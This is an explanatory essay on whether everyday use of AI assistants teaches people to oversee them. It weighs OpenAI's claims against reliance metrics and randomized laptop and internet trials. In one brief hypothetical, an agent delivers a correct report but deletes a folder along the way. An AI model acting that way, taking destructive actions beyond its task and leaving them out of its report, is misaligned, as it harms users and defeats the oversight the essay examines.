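# Does mass access to AI assistants build the judgment needed to oversee them?

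## What does it mean to say that using AI teaches people to oversee it?

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a general-purpose language model that people use by conversation. Some assistants can also act on the user's behalf, for instance by sending email or by writing and running software. Assistants answer most ordinary questions correctly, but their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Somebody therefore has to notice when an assistant is wrong or acting badly and respond suitably, an ability called oversight competence. Companies test their models before release, but after that much of the checking falls to the user.

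BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the company had more than 1 billion active users in July 2026. By early December, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that repeats Bloomberg's reporting.

Some governments now give whole populations access to AI assistants too. One argument for doing so is that people who work with an assistant every day learn what it can and cannot do, and so get better at overseeing it. Testing that argument means first saying what people are supposed to learn, what they would learn it from, and how to measure it.

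### Who makes the claim

The argument goes back at least to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's plan for artificial general intelligence, which it described as AI generally smarter than humans. OpenAI proposed to release a series of ever more powerful systems because it thought a gradual transition was better than a sudden one. It expected this to let society and AI "co-evolve", and to give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening and to "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" while the stakes were still fairly low. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

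Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the point about learning more directly in a June 2026 essay, writing that it "happens through use" and that broad access "can itself enhance safety". Ten months earlier, in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) had compared AI to electricity and clean water and called for free tools that everyone could use. But Lehane also described AI literacy in school curricula, vocational training and workplace learning as part of what wide access requires. The two essays are compatible, but the earlier one expects much of the learning to come from instruction. OpenAI also pays for some teaching. An August 2026 issue of its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, announced a partnership with CodeAI, an education group, to help students learn how AI works and "question its outputs".

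Several other arguments for broad access are made alongside this one but do not depend on it. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, argue that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". That could be true even if no user became better at checking AI, because their concern is that a few companies or governments could hold all the capability. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reported that in October 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended public access on the ground that the benefits far outweigh misuse, scams and hacks. That argument could also favour access even if users learned nothing. The August newsletter openly makes a commercial argument too: broad access creates scale, scale creates new lines of business, and the income pays for better models. OpenAI profits from wide use whether or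 not users learn anything from it, which doesn't make the learning claim false but is a reason to want evidence from outside the company.

Advocates compare AI to the car, which is a good precedent for building institutions around a technology but a weak one for learning through use. In a footnote, Altman and Pachocki explain resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes, by listing what made cars broadly beneficial, namely seatbelts, traffic laws, drivers' licences, crash testing and road infrastructure. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the newsletter AI Resilience notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags, safety campaigns, the enforcement of speed limits and changed norms about drink-driving. Hardly anything on either list is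 a skill that drivers pick up by driving, and drivers have to pass a test to get a licence before they can drive unsupervised.

A more academic version of the resilience argument, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), notes that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as the number of developers grows. It proposes that societies also reduce the harm a given capability causes at a given level of spread, through measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy them afterwards. Its examples include election manipulation and loss of control to AI decision-makers. A public able to check its assistants would be a valuable adaptation of this kind, but that doesn't mean it will develop on its own.

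Some observers expect the opposite. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection of expert views, reports that most of its writers thought people would become "mere passive recipients" of machine-generated advice and judgment unless institutions reinvented themselves around human agency. This is opinion from people who chose to write about the subject, and it is about as strong as evidence as OpenAI's optimistic forecasts.

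Throughout the debate, it is unclear whether societies or individuals are supposed to do the learning. OpenAI's 2023 statement is about both, but a society can learn from wide use even if most users learn nothing. For example, one careful lawyer finds that an assistant has invented a court case, newspapers report it, the company changes the model, and courts write a rule. That takes a few alert people and some institutions that act on what they report. Lehane's "happens through use" reads more naturally as a claim about each person's own skill, and far more people would have to improve for it to be true.

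### The steps from access to judgment

An individual goes from having an account to being a competent overseer in at least six steps: getting access, using the AI, encountering its errors, noticing them, learning a rule from them, and applying the rule to new cases. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

Access to AI can teach people to oversee it only if they use it, and in ways that could teach them something. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a year will learn little from it, and someone who uses it every day to reword email may never ask it for anything that could be false. Usage counts therefore don't show whether people are learning. *Learning Never Stops* (2026), OpenAI's back-to-school report on students and ChatGPT, cautions that its estimates of what students do when they test themselves describe "patterns of use, not learning outcomes". OpenAI also says that its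 broader analysis does not yet establish how often the conversations are productive practice and how often they are a search for a quick answer.

Using an assistant then has to expose the person to errors. Someone who asks ten factual questions a week of an assistant that is right 95% of the time receives about 26 wrong answers a year. If the assistant improves to 99%, that drops to about five. Better assistants therefore give users less practice with errors, and the remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where a layperson is least able to notice them.

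The argument looks weakest at the step where users have to notice errors. An error the user never notices makes the assistant seem reliable, just as a correct answer does. Some errors are obvious, as when code crashes or a recipe fails, but a misread clause in a contract may not surface for years, and a wrong date in a history essay may never surface. Users need ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the assistant on whether its answer was correct, because confidence tends to become more accurate only when people get it. Two well-known habits make errors harder to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, and complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. If the user with 26 errors a year notices one in four, they will recognise six or seven mistakes that year and see more than 500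 answers that seem fine. Such a person might well come to trust the assistant more without getting much better at judging its answers.

From those six or seven mistakes, the user has to work out a rule about when the assistant goes wrong, such as "It invents references when the topic is obscure." A lesson like "It got my cousin's village wrong" covers only one error, and "never believe it" rejects the good answers along with the bad. People can also dismiss an error as a fluke and learn nothing from it.

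The last step is applying what people have learned to new cases, including new models. Someone who concluded in 2023 that chatbots cannot do arithmetic, and who still acts on that belief, now rejects good answers. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's explicit assumption that AI progress will involve no phase changes, or points at which systems become different in kind. If progress is smooth, the habits people form with this year's assistant have a fair chance of working next year. If it isn't, those habits could fail just when mistakes become more serious, and the case for learning gradually while mistakes do little harm would be much weaker.

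Failures along such a path compound. In an invented example where 80% of the people who reach each step get through it, only about 26% get through all six (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A claim can therefore sound likely at every step and still be false of most people. Instruction could supply the missing steps. In an afternoon, a teacher can hand out answers with planted errors, reveal which were wrong, and explain the pattern, which a year of ordinary use might not do.

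### What there is to learn

Oversight competence includes several abilities that research tends to measure separately. *Calibrated reliance* means following an assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice, including when their own first answer was right, and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *Error detection* is the narrower ability to notice that a particular output is wrong, with or without knowing the correct answer. *Useful skepticism* is doubt directed mainly at outputs that are likely to be wrong or would have serious consequences if they were, rather than at all outputs equally.

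These overlap, but a person can have one without another. A nurse who notices an odd figure in a suggested dose, then assumes the machine is right, has detected an error but still over-relied on the machine. Someone who accepts an assistant's spelling fixes unchecked but looks up every dose shows useful skepticism even before detecting a mistake, because the skill is deciding what to check. A person who has learned only that the assistant is good at French and bad at local bus times can rely on it sensibly without being able to tell a good bus answer from a bad one.

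The skills people need also depend on their role. A user who checks an answer judges one output, often has a source to compare it with, and can ignore it. A worker who supervises an agent, an assistant that carries out a task through many actions, has to decide what it may touch, follow a long record of what it did, and interrupt before something irreversible happens. Checking only the final product can miss harm, because an agent can deliver a correct report and delete a folder along the way. Far fewer people have had practice supervising agents. In September 2026, more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for workplace tasks and coding, compared with over 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina.

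Citizens face yet another task when they judge AI policy. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Citizens would have to judge whether such limits are wise, who should enforce them and whether a company's proposal serves the public. Those questions concern institutions, incentives and risks that no single user can observe, and asking a chatbot for recipes does not help a person answer them. Heavy use might even mislead people, because many pleasant and accurate conversations are weak evidence about rare failures or about systems the public has never used. So even if there is evidence that practice makes people better at checking answers, it would not by itself show that practice makes them better at supervising agents or at voting.

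### Measuring reliance

Counting correct final answers is an obvious but flawed way to measure whether someone uses an assistant well. For example, suppose a person answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. The person then sees the assistant's advice, which is right on 80 of the questions, and may change any answer.

| | Person right at first | Person wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
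| Advice right | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

On the 50 questions where both are right, the person's answer doesn't need to change. On the 10 where both are wrong, we assume the person stays wrong. The result therefore depends on the other 40. Following the advice would correct a mistake on 30 of them and spoil a right answer on 10.

Researchers have a pair of measures for exactly these cases. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, take them from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of good corrections that people adopt: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, how often did the person switch to the AI's answer? *Relative self-reliance* is the share of bad advice that they resist: of the cases where the person was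 right and the AI wrong, how often did the person hold on? Ideal use would bring both to 100%. In the example, the final score is

score = 50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance)

and very different people end up close together.

| How the person treats advice | Good corrections adopted (of 30) | Bad advice resisted (of 10) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 30 | 0 | 80 |
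| Checks competently | 24 | 7 | 81 |
| Distrusts it generally | 9 | 7 | 66 |
| Ignores it | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The competent checker catches seven errors that the blind follower accepts, but also rejects six good corrections by being too careful, and so finishes one point ahead. If the checker had accepted 21 good corrections instead of 24, the checker would score 78, below the blind follower.

The comparison shifts further against the checker as assistants improve. Suppose the advice is right on 95 of the 100 questions, with its errors spread evenly over the person's right and wrong answers. The follower now scores 95. Someone who, like the checker, adopts 80% of good corrections and resists 70% of bad advice scores about 89 or 90. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that checking is a bad habit, and for low-stakes questions that might be right.

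It stops being right when some errors do more damage than others. In the original 100 questions, giving up a right answer for a wrong one might do five times the damage of missing a correction, for example if the wrong answer leads a patient to stop a medicine. The follower's ten bad switches would then do 50 units of damage. The checker's three bad switches and six missed corrections would do 21, and the 30 corrections missed by ignoring the assistant would do 30. If a bad switch did ten times the damage of a missed correction, the checker's total would rise to 36, and ignoring the assistant, still at 30, would do the least damage. Whether doubt is useful therefore depends on the stakes as well as the error rate, which is why the definition of useful skepticism mentions both.

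The same pattern appears in real data. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them answers and cited sources from an AI system, CORA, and let them revise. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians passed up about a third of the good corrections (relative AI reliance was 64.3%) and gave way to about a third of the bad advice that contradicted them (relative self-reliance was 64.6%). The self-reliance estimate is rough because it rests on only 48 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who copied every answer would, on average, have scored higher than the physicians did after revising their own.

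Both averages varied widely with whether CORA's citations seemed to support its answer. When physicians judged that at least one citation did, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, against 34.0% when none seemed to. But they resisted incorrect advice 34.8% of the time with apparent support and 92.0% without it. Among the 23 cases in which a physician was right, CORA was wrong and a citation appeared to support CORA, the physician abandoned the right answer 15 times. The study did not assign citation support at random, so physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. It also tested reliance in a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether months with such a system would have made anyone better at deciding when to rely on it.

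### Suspicion and discernment

Relative self-reliance also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish someone who can tell bad advice from good from someone who rejects most advice. In the table above, the competent checker and the general distruster both resist seven of the ten bad pieces of advice, but the distruster does so by turning down 70% of all advice, good or bad.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Treat wrong advice as the signal. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right advice that the same person rejects. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

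*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A second quantity, the criterion, equals −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] and describes how readily the person says no to anything. On the 40 questions that matter, the checker has *H* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.20, so *d′* is about 1.37. For the distruster both rates are 0.70 and *d′* is zero. All that person's extra resistance is general suspicion.

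This matters for judging any attempt to make the public more careful. Imagine people who resist five of the ten bad pieces of advice and adopt 24 of the 30 good ones. After seeing a warning that AI makes mistakes, they resist seven of the bad pieces and adopt only 18 of the good ones. The warning has made them more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. Their sensitivity has slipped from 0.84 to 0.78, and their final score has dropped from 79 to 75. A report that gave only the number of bad pieces resisted would show a large gain in error-catching.

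High sensitivity does not prove that a person examined the advice, either. People often have some sense of which of their own answers are right, so someone who keeps the answers they feel sure of and gives up the ones they feel less sure of can do well on these 40 questions without reading the assistant's reasoning. This strategy is sensible, but it will fail on any subject the person knows nothing about. An experiment to test error detection therefore has to ask people to judge the assistant's answer itself, and ideally to identify the mistake.

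Confidence has to be measured separately. A person's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers they call 80% likely to be right turn out to be right. The usual summary is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *Y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is correct and *Y* is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A person can be well calibrated and still be completely unable to find errors. The blind follower who says "80% sure" about each of the 100 answers is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 are wrong, and scores 0.16. Suppose another person also has 80 right answers, but says 90% about 80 of the answers, 72 of which are right, and 40% about the other 20, 8 of which are right. That person is equally well calibrated but can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, and scores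 0.12.

Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that the Brier score thus mixes calibration with discrimination, so researchers should report accuracy and calibration beside it. Many studies ask people to rate their confidence on a slider from "guessing" to "certain". Trattner warns that rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1 does not turn them into probabilities, so they cannot show that people are overconfident.

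### Testing for learning

The claim that using AI teaches people to oversee it is about change over time, so testing it requires comparing people with different histories of use. Everything so far describes how people behave with an assistant at one moment. Researchers use unassisted tests, in which people work on new problems without the AI, usually after a delay, because any improvement in scores while the assistant is present may come from the assistant. Studies that use different tests often report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

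Trattner, who works on fact-checking with AI help, defines two quantities that keep present help apart from later ability. The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* compares people who practised in different ways:

ETE(*c*, *k*) = E[*Y*(delayed test after practice *c*) − *Y*(delayed test after practice *k*)]

Here *Y* is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one, and E stands for the average over people and over claims that they have not seen before. Everyone takes the same kind of test, after the same delay and with the same non-AI resources, such as web search. Only the earlier practice differs. The *Tool-Removal Cost* holds the earlier practice fixed and varies whether the tool is available now:

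TRC(*c*) = E[*Y*(test with the tool) − *Y*(test without the tool)], for people who have all had practice *c*

No one can take the same test on the same claim both with and without the tool, so an experimenter has to assign the conditions at random and compare averages. The name of the second quantity, Tool-Removal Cost, is slightly misleading, as Trattner acknowledges. A large Tool-Removal Cost means that the tool helps at the moment. It does not show deskilling, the loss of an ability because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. Even someone whose skill has never changed will have a large Tool-Removal Cost if the tool is good enough.

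The protocol randomly assigns people to one of four practice groups. In the first, the AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person judges the claim. In the second, the AI shows evidence and requires an initial judgment before it reveals the same verdict. The third group checks comparable claims using ordinary resources without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time. The delayed test might come 7 to 14 days later.

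Trattner's made-up example shows why a study needs both of the last two groups. Suppose delayed accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice, and that the tool raises immediate accuracy by 20 percentage points. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is then zero against practice without AI and +10 points against no practice. Trattner calls the first result "verification on loan" because people are more accurate while they have the tool but keep no more than they would have gained by practising without it. The second result shows that they still learned something. To conclude that two groups are equivalent, and not just that no difference was found, a researcher has to decide in advance how small a gap would count as negligible, and the data have to be precise enough to rule out a larger one.

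This is a framework and a protocol, and Trattner presents no data validating its categories. It also needs some adapting to fit the access claim, because fact-checking a headline unaided is a different task from judging an assistant. A test of oversight would give people new AI answers, some right and some wrong, with no second AI to help, and score relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and sensitivity. The practice beforehand would also have to include wrong advice because, as Trattner notes, researchers cannot learn from an assistant that is always correct whether people rely appropriately on one that isn't.

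The comparison group determines what the experiment can show. Comparing people who had access with people who had none tests whether use teaches anything. A government deciding how to spend money needs to compare access alone with access plus a few hours of instruction, or with instruction alone. People with access could outscore people without it on the delayed test but still do much worse than people who took a short course. Lehane would then be right that people learn through use, but funding access would still be a poor way to teach them.

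## What did giving people computers and internet access teach them?

Between 2006 and 2012, 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean distributed nearly 10 million laptops to children in public schools (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, 2024). Supporters expected children to learn by exploring the laptops, an argument much like the one now made for chatbots. Several places chose at random who got a laptop first, so these programs are probably the best past test of whether access teaches people anything.

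### Why a lottery is the right test

People who own a computer differ from people who don't in ways that also affect what they learn. In American survey data reported in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010), teenagers with a computer at home were over 10 percentage points more likely to be enrolled in school than teenagers without one. Adjusting for family income, parents' education and occupation, and other background differences reduced the gap to 1.4 points. Since these measured differences explained most of the gap, unmeasured ones, such as how much the parents cared about school, may well explain the rest.

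A lottery avoids selection bias because winners and losers start out alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) reports that survey-based estimates of how much home computers help community college students were nearly ten times as large as estimates from a randomized experiment. Comparing heavy chatbot users with light ones is open to the same bias, because daily users may have been better at spotting errors, or more trusting, before they opened an account.

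These trials mostly compare everyone who was offered a computer with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it:

effect of the offer = E[*Y* | offered] − E[*Y* | not offered]

Here *Y* is the outcome, such as a test score. Economists call the offer's effect on *Y* the intention-to-treat effect. It suits a claim about access because a government can offer people a tool but can't make them use it. The effect on people who own a computer only because of the offer is larger, and dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the change in ownership gives a rough estimate of it. If an offer raises ownership from 26% to 81% and scores by 0.05 standard deviations, the effect per extra owner is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09 standard deviations. The division is valid only if the offer affects scores solely through ownership.

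A finding of "no effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. The useful figure is the largest effect consistent with the data, usually the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

### One Laptop per Child in rural Peru

One Laptop per Child came out of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which announced a "$100 laptop" in 2005. Governments ended up paying closer to $200. The laptop, called the XO, was cheap, sturdy and designed for children in poor regions. The project predicted in its mission statement that children with access to it would "get engaged in their own education". Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) note in *Technology and Child Development* that the project's website offered little guidance on how teachers should use the laptops in lessons. Peru bought 902,000 XO laptops, more than any other country.

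Cristia and colleagues ran the first large randomized evaluation, in 319 small rural schools. They assigned 209 schools to receive laptops and 110 to go without, and tested pupils after about 15 months. The treated schools had 1.18 computers per student, and the others had 0.12. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in treated schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the other schools, and 42% had used one at home, compared with 4%.

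Mathematics and language scores did not change. The estimated effect on the average of the two was 0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.055, so the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 0.11. Attendance, homework time and motivation didn't change either. Each laptop held about 200 e-books, and only 26% of children in the comparison schools had more than five books at home, but the children given laptops read no more than before. The ways children used the laptops partly explain these results. Logs from the laptops show that they spent much of their time on the word processor, games, music, and sound and video recording. The software also had no direct link to the mathematics and language curriculum.

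The one encouraging result came from three general cognitive tests, of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed. Pupils with laptops scored between 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations higher. The combined gain was 0.11, about what a child would normally gain in five months, but it was statistically borderline (*p* = 0.068). In about 40% of schools the testers also gave pupils too much time on two of the three tests, though equally often in both groups. The pupils with laptops rated their own competence at school slightly lower. Cristia and colleagues guess that using the laptops made children more aware of their own limitations, an effect that would be welcome in anyone who has to oversee a machine.

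*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 other schools from the same program for ten years, because fifteen months may have been too short: teachers might need years to work out what to do with computers, and children might benefit later. Of these schools, 296 had been drawn to receive laptops in 2009. Second-graders' national exam results from 2009 to 2016 showed no improvement, and the 2024 working paper version rules out gains above 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. Each of those pupils had had a laptop for only two years, but pupils whom the researchers traced to eighth grade did no better.

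In 2011 the government began sending laptops to the comparison schools too, and by 2019 these schools had about 0.4 per student. The later results of the long follow-up therefore compare schools with many laptops to schools with fewer, which makes a benefit harder to detect. A large benefit would probably still have shown up.

There was weak evidence of harm, and even weaker evidence of benefit. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in schools given laptops than in the comparison schools, where it was 86.9%. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' own summary for general readers, describes this difference as barely significant at the 10% level after adjusting for testing multiple outcomes. The working paper also found that the share of children finishing primary school on time was 2.2 percentage points lower, but the final version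 reports no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school.

The children did learn how to use the laptop. In 2013, four years into the program, the researchers surveyed and tested pupils in 140 of the schools. Pupils in schools that had received laptops were clearly better at operating an XO. They did no better on an overall index of cognitive skills, so the earlier cognitive gain did not reappear in this second group of schools. Nobody retested computer skills after ten years, so it is unknown whether even those lasted.

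The teachers' results seem to me the most relevant to a population of adults — they were grown-ups with a professional reason to learn.

Teachers in treated schools were 35 percentage points more likely to report training on the XO laptop than those in comparison schools, where 28% had had some. Although most had a week of training, after four years they were not significantly better than the comparison teachers at using the XO, ordinary computers or the internet. They used computers in class for 0.8 hours a week more than the comparison teachers, who used them for 3.7 hours. *The Effect of One Laptop Per Child on Teachers' Pedagogical Practices* (Yamada, Lavado and Montenegro, 2016) found that the laptops made teachers 6 to 13 percentage points less likely to use cooperative, student-centred methods.

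### Laptops and internet at home

Rural Peru might be an unusually hard place to learn from a laptop. Hardly any of the schools had internet access, and many kept the laptops locked up for fear of damage. Trials in Lima, the capital, came closer to testing the effects of owning a computer.

In *One Laptop per Child at Home*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015) used a lottery to give about 1,000 XO laptops to primary school children for use at home. The winners scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on a test of operating the XO, a large effect. They did no better in schoolwork or abstract reasoning, and their teachers reported that they put in less effort.

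*Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, which offered free high-speed internet to 354 of 540 laptop winners in grades 3 to 5, about a year after the laptops arrived. Families also got manuals and training sessions covering educational websites such as Khan Academy and Wikipedia. When tested five months after the internet offer, children with both a laptop and internet did not score measurably higher in mathematics or reading than children who had won nothing. The data rule out improvements above 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.13 in reading. This time teachers saw no difference in effort.

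The Lima researchers also found that skill on the donated XO laptop partly carried over to other computers. The XO ran Linux with its own child-friendly interface, so a test on a Windows computer shows whether children had learned general computer skills or only how to use the XO. The Peruvian surveys allow a similar comparison in rural areas.

| Gain, in standard deviations | Rural schools, four years (Cueto and colleagues) | Lima homes, laptop and internet (Malamud and colleagues) |
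|---|---|---|
| Operating the XO laptop | 0.41 | about 1 |
| Operating an ordinary computer | 0.17 (borderline) | 0.21 |
| Using the internet | none | 0.33 |
| Mathematics and reading | none | none |
| General cognitive skills (index) | none | none |

The children gained less on tests that were less like what they had practised, and they gained nothing in mathematics. In Lima the gain on a Windows computer was about a fifth of the gain on the XO. Almost all of the improvement in internet skills came from internet access, since children who had it also outscored those with only a laptop, by 0.26.

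Fairlie and Robinson tested the effect of computer access in California, where computers were already common. They recruited 1,123 students in grades 6 to 10 who had no computer at home and randomly chose 559 to receive a refurbished one early in the school year. The others got theirs at the end of the year. The researchers gave no training, to isolate the effect of the computer itself. By the end of the year, students who got computers early used a computer for 2.5 more hours a week than the others, who averaged 4.2 hours. They spent about 0.8 of those extra hours on schoolwork, 0.8 on games and 0.6 on social networking.

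Giving students home computers didn't affect their grades, test scores, attendance or homework. The confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.05 standard deviations for English scores and from −0.16 to 0.04 for mathematics. Ownership differed by 55 percentage points between the groups, so the effect per extra owner could be about twice as large, but any benefit would still be small. More surprisingly, the students didn't learn more about computers either. This is probably because they already used computers at school and elsewhere, so having one at home gave them more time with something they could already operate.

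The evidence from Romania is weaker because the government did not assign computer vouchers at random. It ranked low-income applicants by income per family member and gave 200-euro vouchers towards a computer to the poorest families until the money ran out. In 2008 the cutoff was about $27 a month per person. Malamud and Pop-Eleches compared families just below the cutoff with families just above it, reasoning that a few dollars of income should make little difference by itself. Applicants didn't know the cutoff in advance, which makes the comparison more credible.

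The computer vouchers raised children's scores on a test of computer skills by about a third of a standard deviation and lowered their school grades by about the same amount. Their abstract reasoning also seemed to improve. The Ministry of Education had offered voucher winners 530 multimedia lessons in subjects from mathematics to history, but few parents reported having any educational software installed, and the children mostly played games. Where parents had rules about homework, grades fell less, without a smaller gain in computer skills. But families choose their own rules, so other differences between families may explain this result.

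### Software that teaches

Technology can raise test scores when it comes with a teaching plan. Mindspark, an Indian learning program, tests each student and then teaches at that student's level. In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian used a lottery to award free places at after-school centres in Delhi that ran Mindspark. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the losers. The students had all asked to take part, and there were only 619 of them, according to a summary, also titled *Disrupting Education?*, by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials.

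Mindspark also raised scores under more ordinary conditions, though by less. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, moved it into government schools in Rajasthan, where it replaced between a quarter and a half of the weekly lessons in mathematics and Hindi. Forty schools with about 6,500 students got it and 40 did not. After 18 months, students in the Mindspark schools had gained 0.22 standard deviations more in mathematics and 0.20 more in Hindi than students in the other schools. The extra gains were equal to half to two-thirds of what students in the other schools learned in the same time.

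Two findings are relevant to teaching through chatbots: learning rose with the time students spent on Mindspark, and that time depended partly on staffing. At first, each school had a paid assistant to look after its computer lab. When the project cut costs in the third year by sharing one assistant among three or four schools, students spent less time on Mindspark and the estimated gains shrank, although this comparison was not randomized.

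A test set at the wrong level can miss real learning. Students who had clearly improved on the researchers' tests did no better in their school exams. The average eighth-grader was working at a fourth-grade level in mathematics, so a student who moved up to fifth-grade work had learned a good deal but still couldn't answer eighth-grade questions. A study of whether people had become better at judging AI could likewise miss real improvement if it tested them only on very subtle errors.

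Even a planned program can fail. In Haryana, another Indian state, de Barros (2023) evaluated a program across 240 schools that encouraged teachers to blend technology into their lessons. After 11 months, it had lowered mathematics scores by 0.15 standard deviations. De Barros ruled out poor implementation and found that teaching had got worse, perhaps because adjusting to a new method takes effort. Muralidharan and Singh mention similar disappointments, including a large trial of Khan Academy in Brazilian schools that found no average effect. The Indian results suggest that good instruction can do what access alone did not, but a government would have to test its own course before assuming that it works.

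### Did the internet teach people to judge sources?

Judging a web page is closer to overseeing an AI assistant than any of the outcomes so far, because a reader has to decide whether to believe fluent text that may be wrong or may serve somebody's interest. If years of use taught that kind of judgment, teenagers in rich countries should be good at it. Over 95% of 15-year-olds in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had an internet connection at home, according to a figure that Malamud and colleagues cite.

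High school students with internet access are mostly bad at judging what they find online. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021), Breakstone, Smith, Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford University gave 3,446 American high school students six tasks and a live internet connection. The sample matched the make-up of the country's high school population. One task asked students to assess a website that claimed to publish factual reports on climate science, and 96% never found out that the organization behind it had ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two-thirds couldn't tell news stories from advertisements on a popular site's home page. More than half thought an anonymous video, actually filmed in Russia, was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States.

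The students were online and could have checked all this in a minute or two, but many instead judged a site by its appearance, its domain name, the claims on its "About" page, or the amount of information it contained. Professional fact-checkers tend to leave a page quickly and look up what others say about it. Schools can teach this habit, called lateral reading, but most of these students had evidently not learned it from years of browsing.

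The International Computer and Information Literacy Study covers more countries and a broader set of skills, including finding, evaluating and producing information. It tests eighth graders, who are about 14. In the latest round, in 2023, 43% of students in the participating European Union countries scored below the level that the European Commission treats as basic digital competence. American students scored lower on average than in 2018, though the pandemic came between the two rounds and may have contributed to the decline.

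Neither study compared people with and without internet access, so neither shows how much the internet taught them. The same students might have done even worse without it. But the results are evidence against the stronger claim that using the internet is enough to build judgment, because most of these students failed fairly simple checks after years of use.

Differences in feedback may explain why children new to computers became better at operating them while source-checking stayed poor. A child who presses the wrong icon on a laptop sees at once that the wrong thing has opened, and tries another. A teenager who takes an advertisement for news gets no such signal and carries on reading. No trial has isolated feedback as the cause. Missing a chatbot's error is much more like misreading the advertisement than pressing the wrong icon, because the mistake has no visible consequences.

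### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The laptop trials are weaker evidence about chatbots than their clean designs might suggest, because they mostly measured schoolwork and operating skill and hardly measured skepticism. Recording videos doesn't make children better at mathematics, so the flat mathematics scores are little help in judging whether using an assistant makes people better at checking assistants. An advocate of access could fairly point out that the skill closest to what the children practised, operating the laptop, rose sharply in Peru.

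But a person can become expert at writing prompts, uploading files and switching between models without learning which answers to doubt. Laptops gave children little chance to practise spotting a tool's errors, because a word processor doesn't produce false statements of its own. The trials therefore can't rule out that chatbot use teaches this skill. They do suggest that surveys showing people are comfortable and fluent with AI would be poor evidence that they have learned it.

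A chatbot also differs from a laptop in that it can explain an answer, set a quiz, and adjust to what the learner already knows, which potentially makes it more like Mindspark than like an XO. *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the ten-year study in Peru, concludes that personal technology without guidance is "both costly and insufficient" to improve education. The brief doesn't assume that its findings apply to AI, and it leaves the question of what AI might add for future research.

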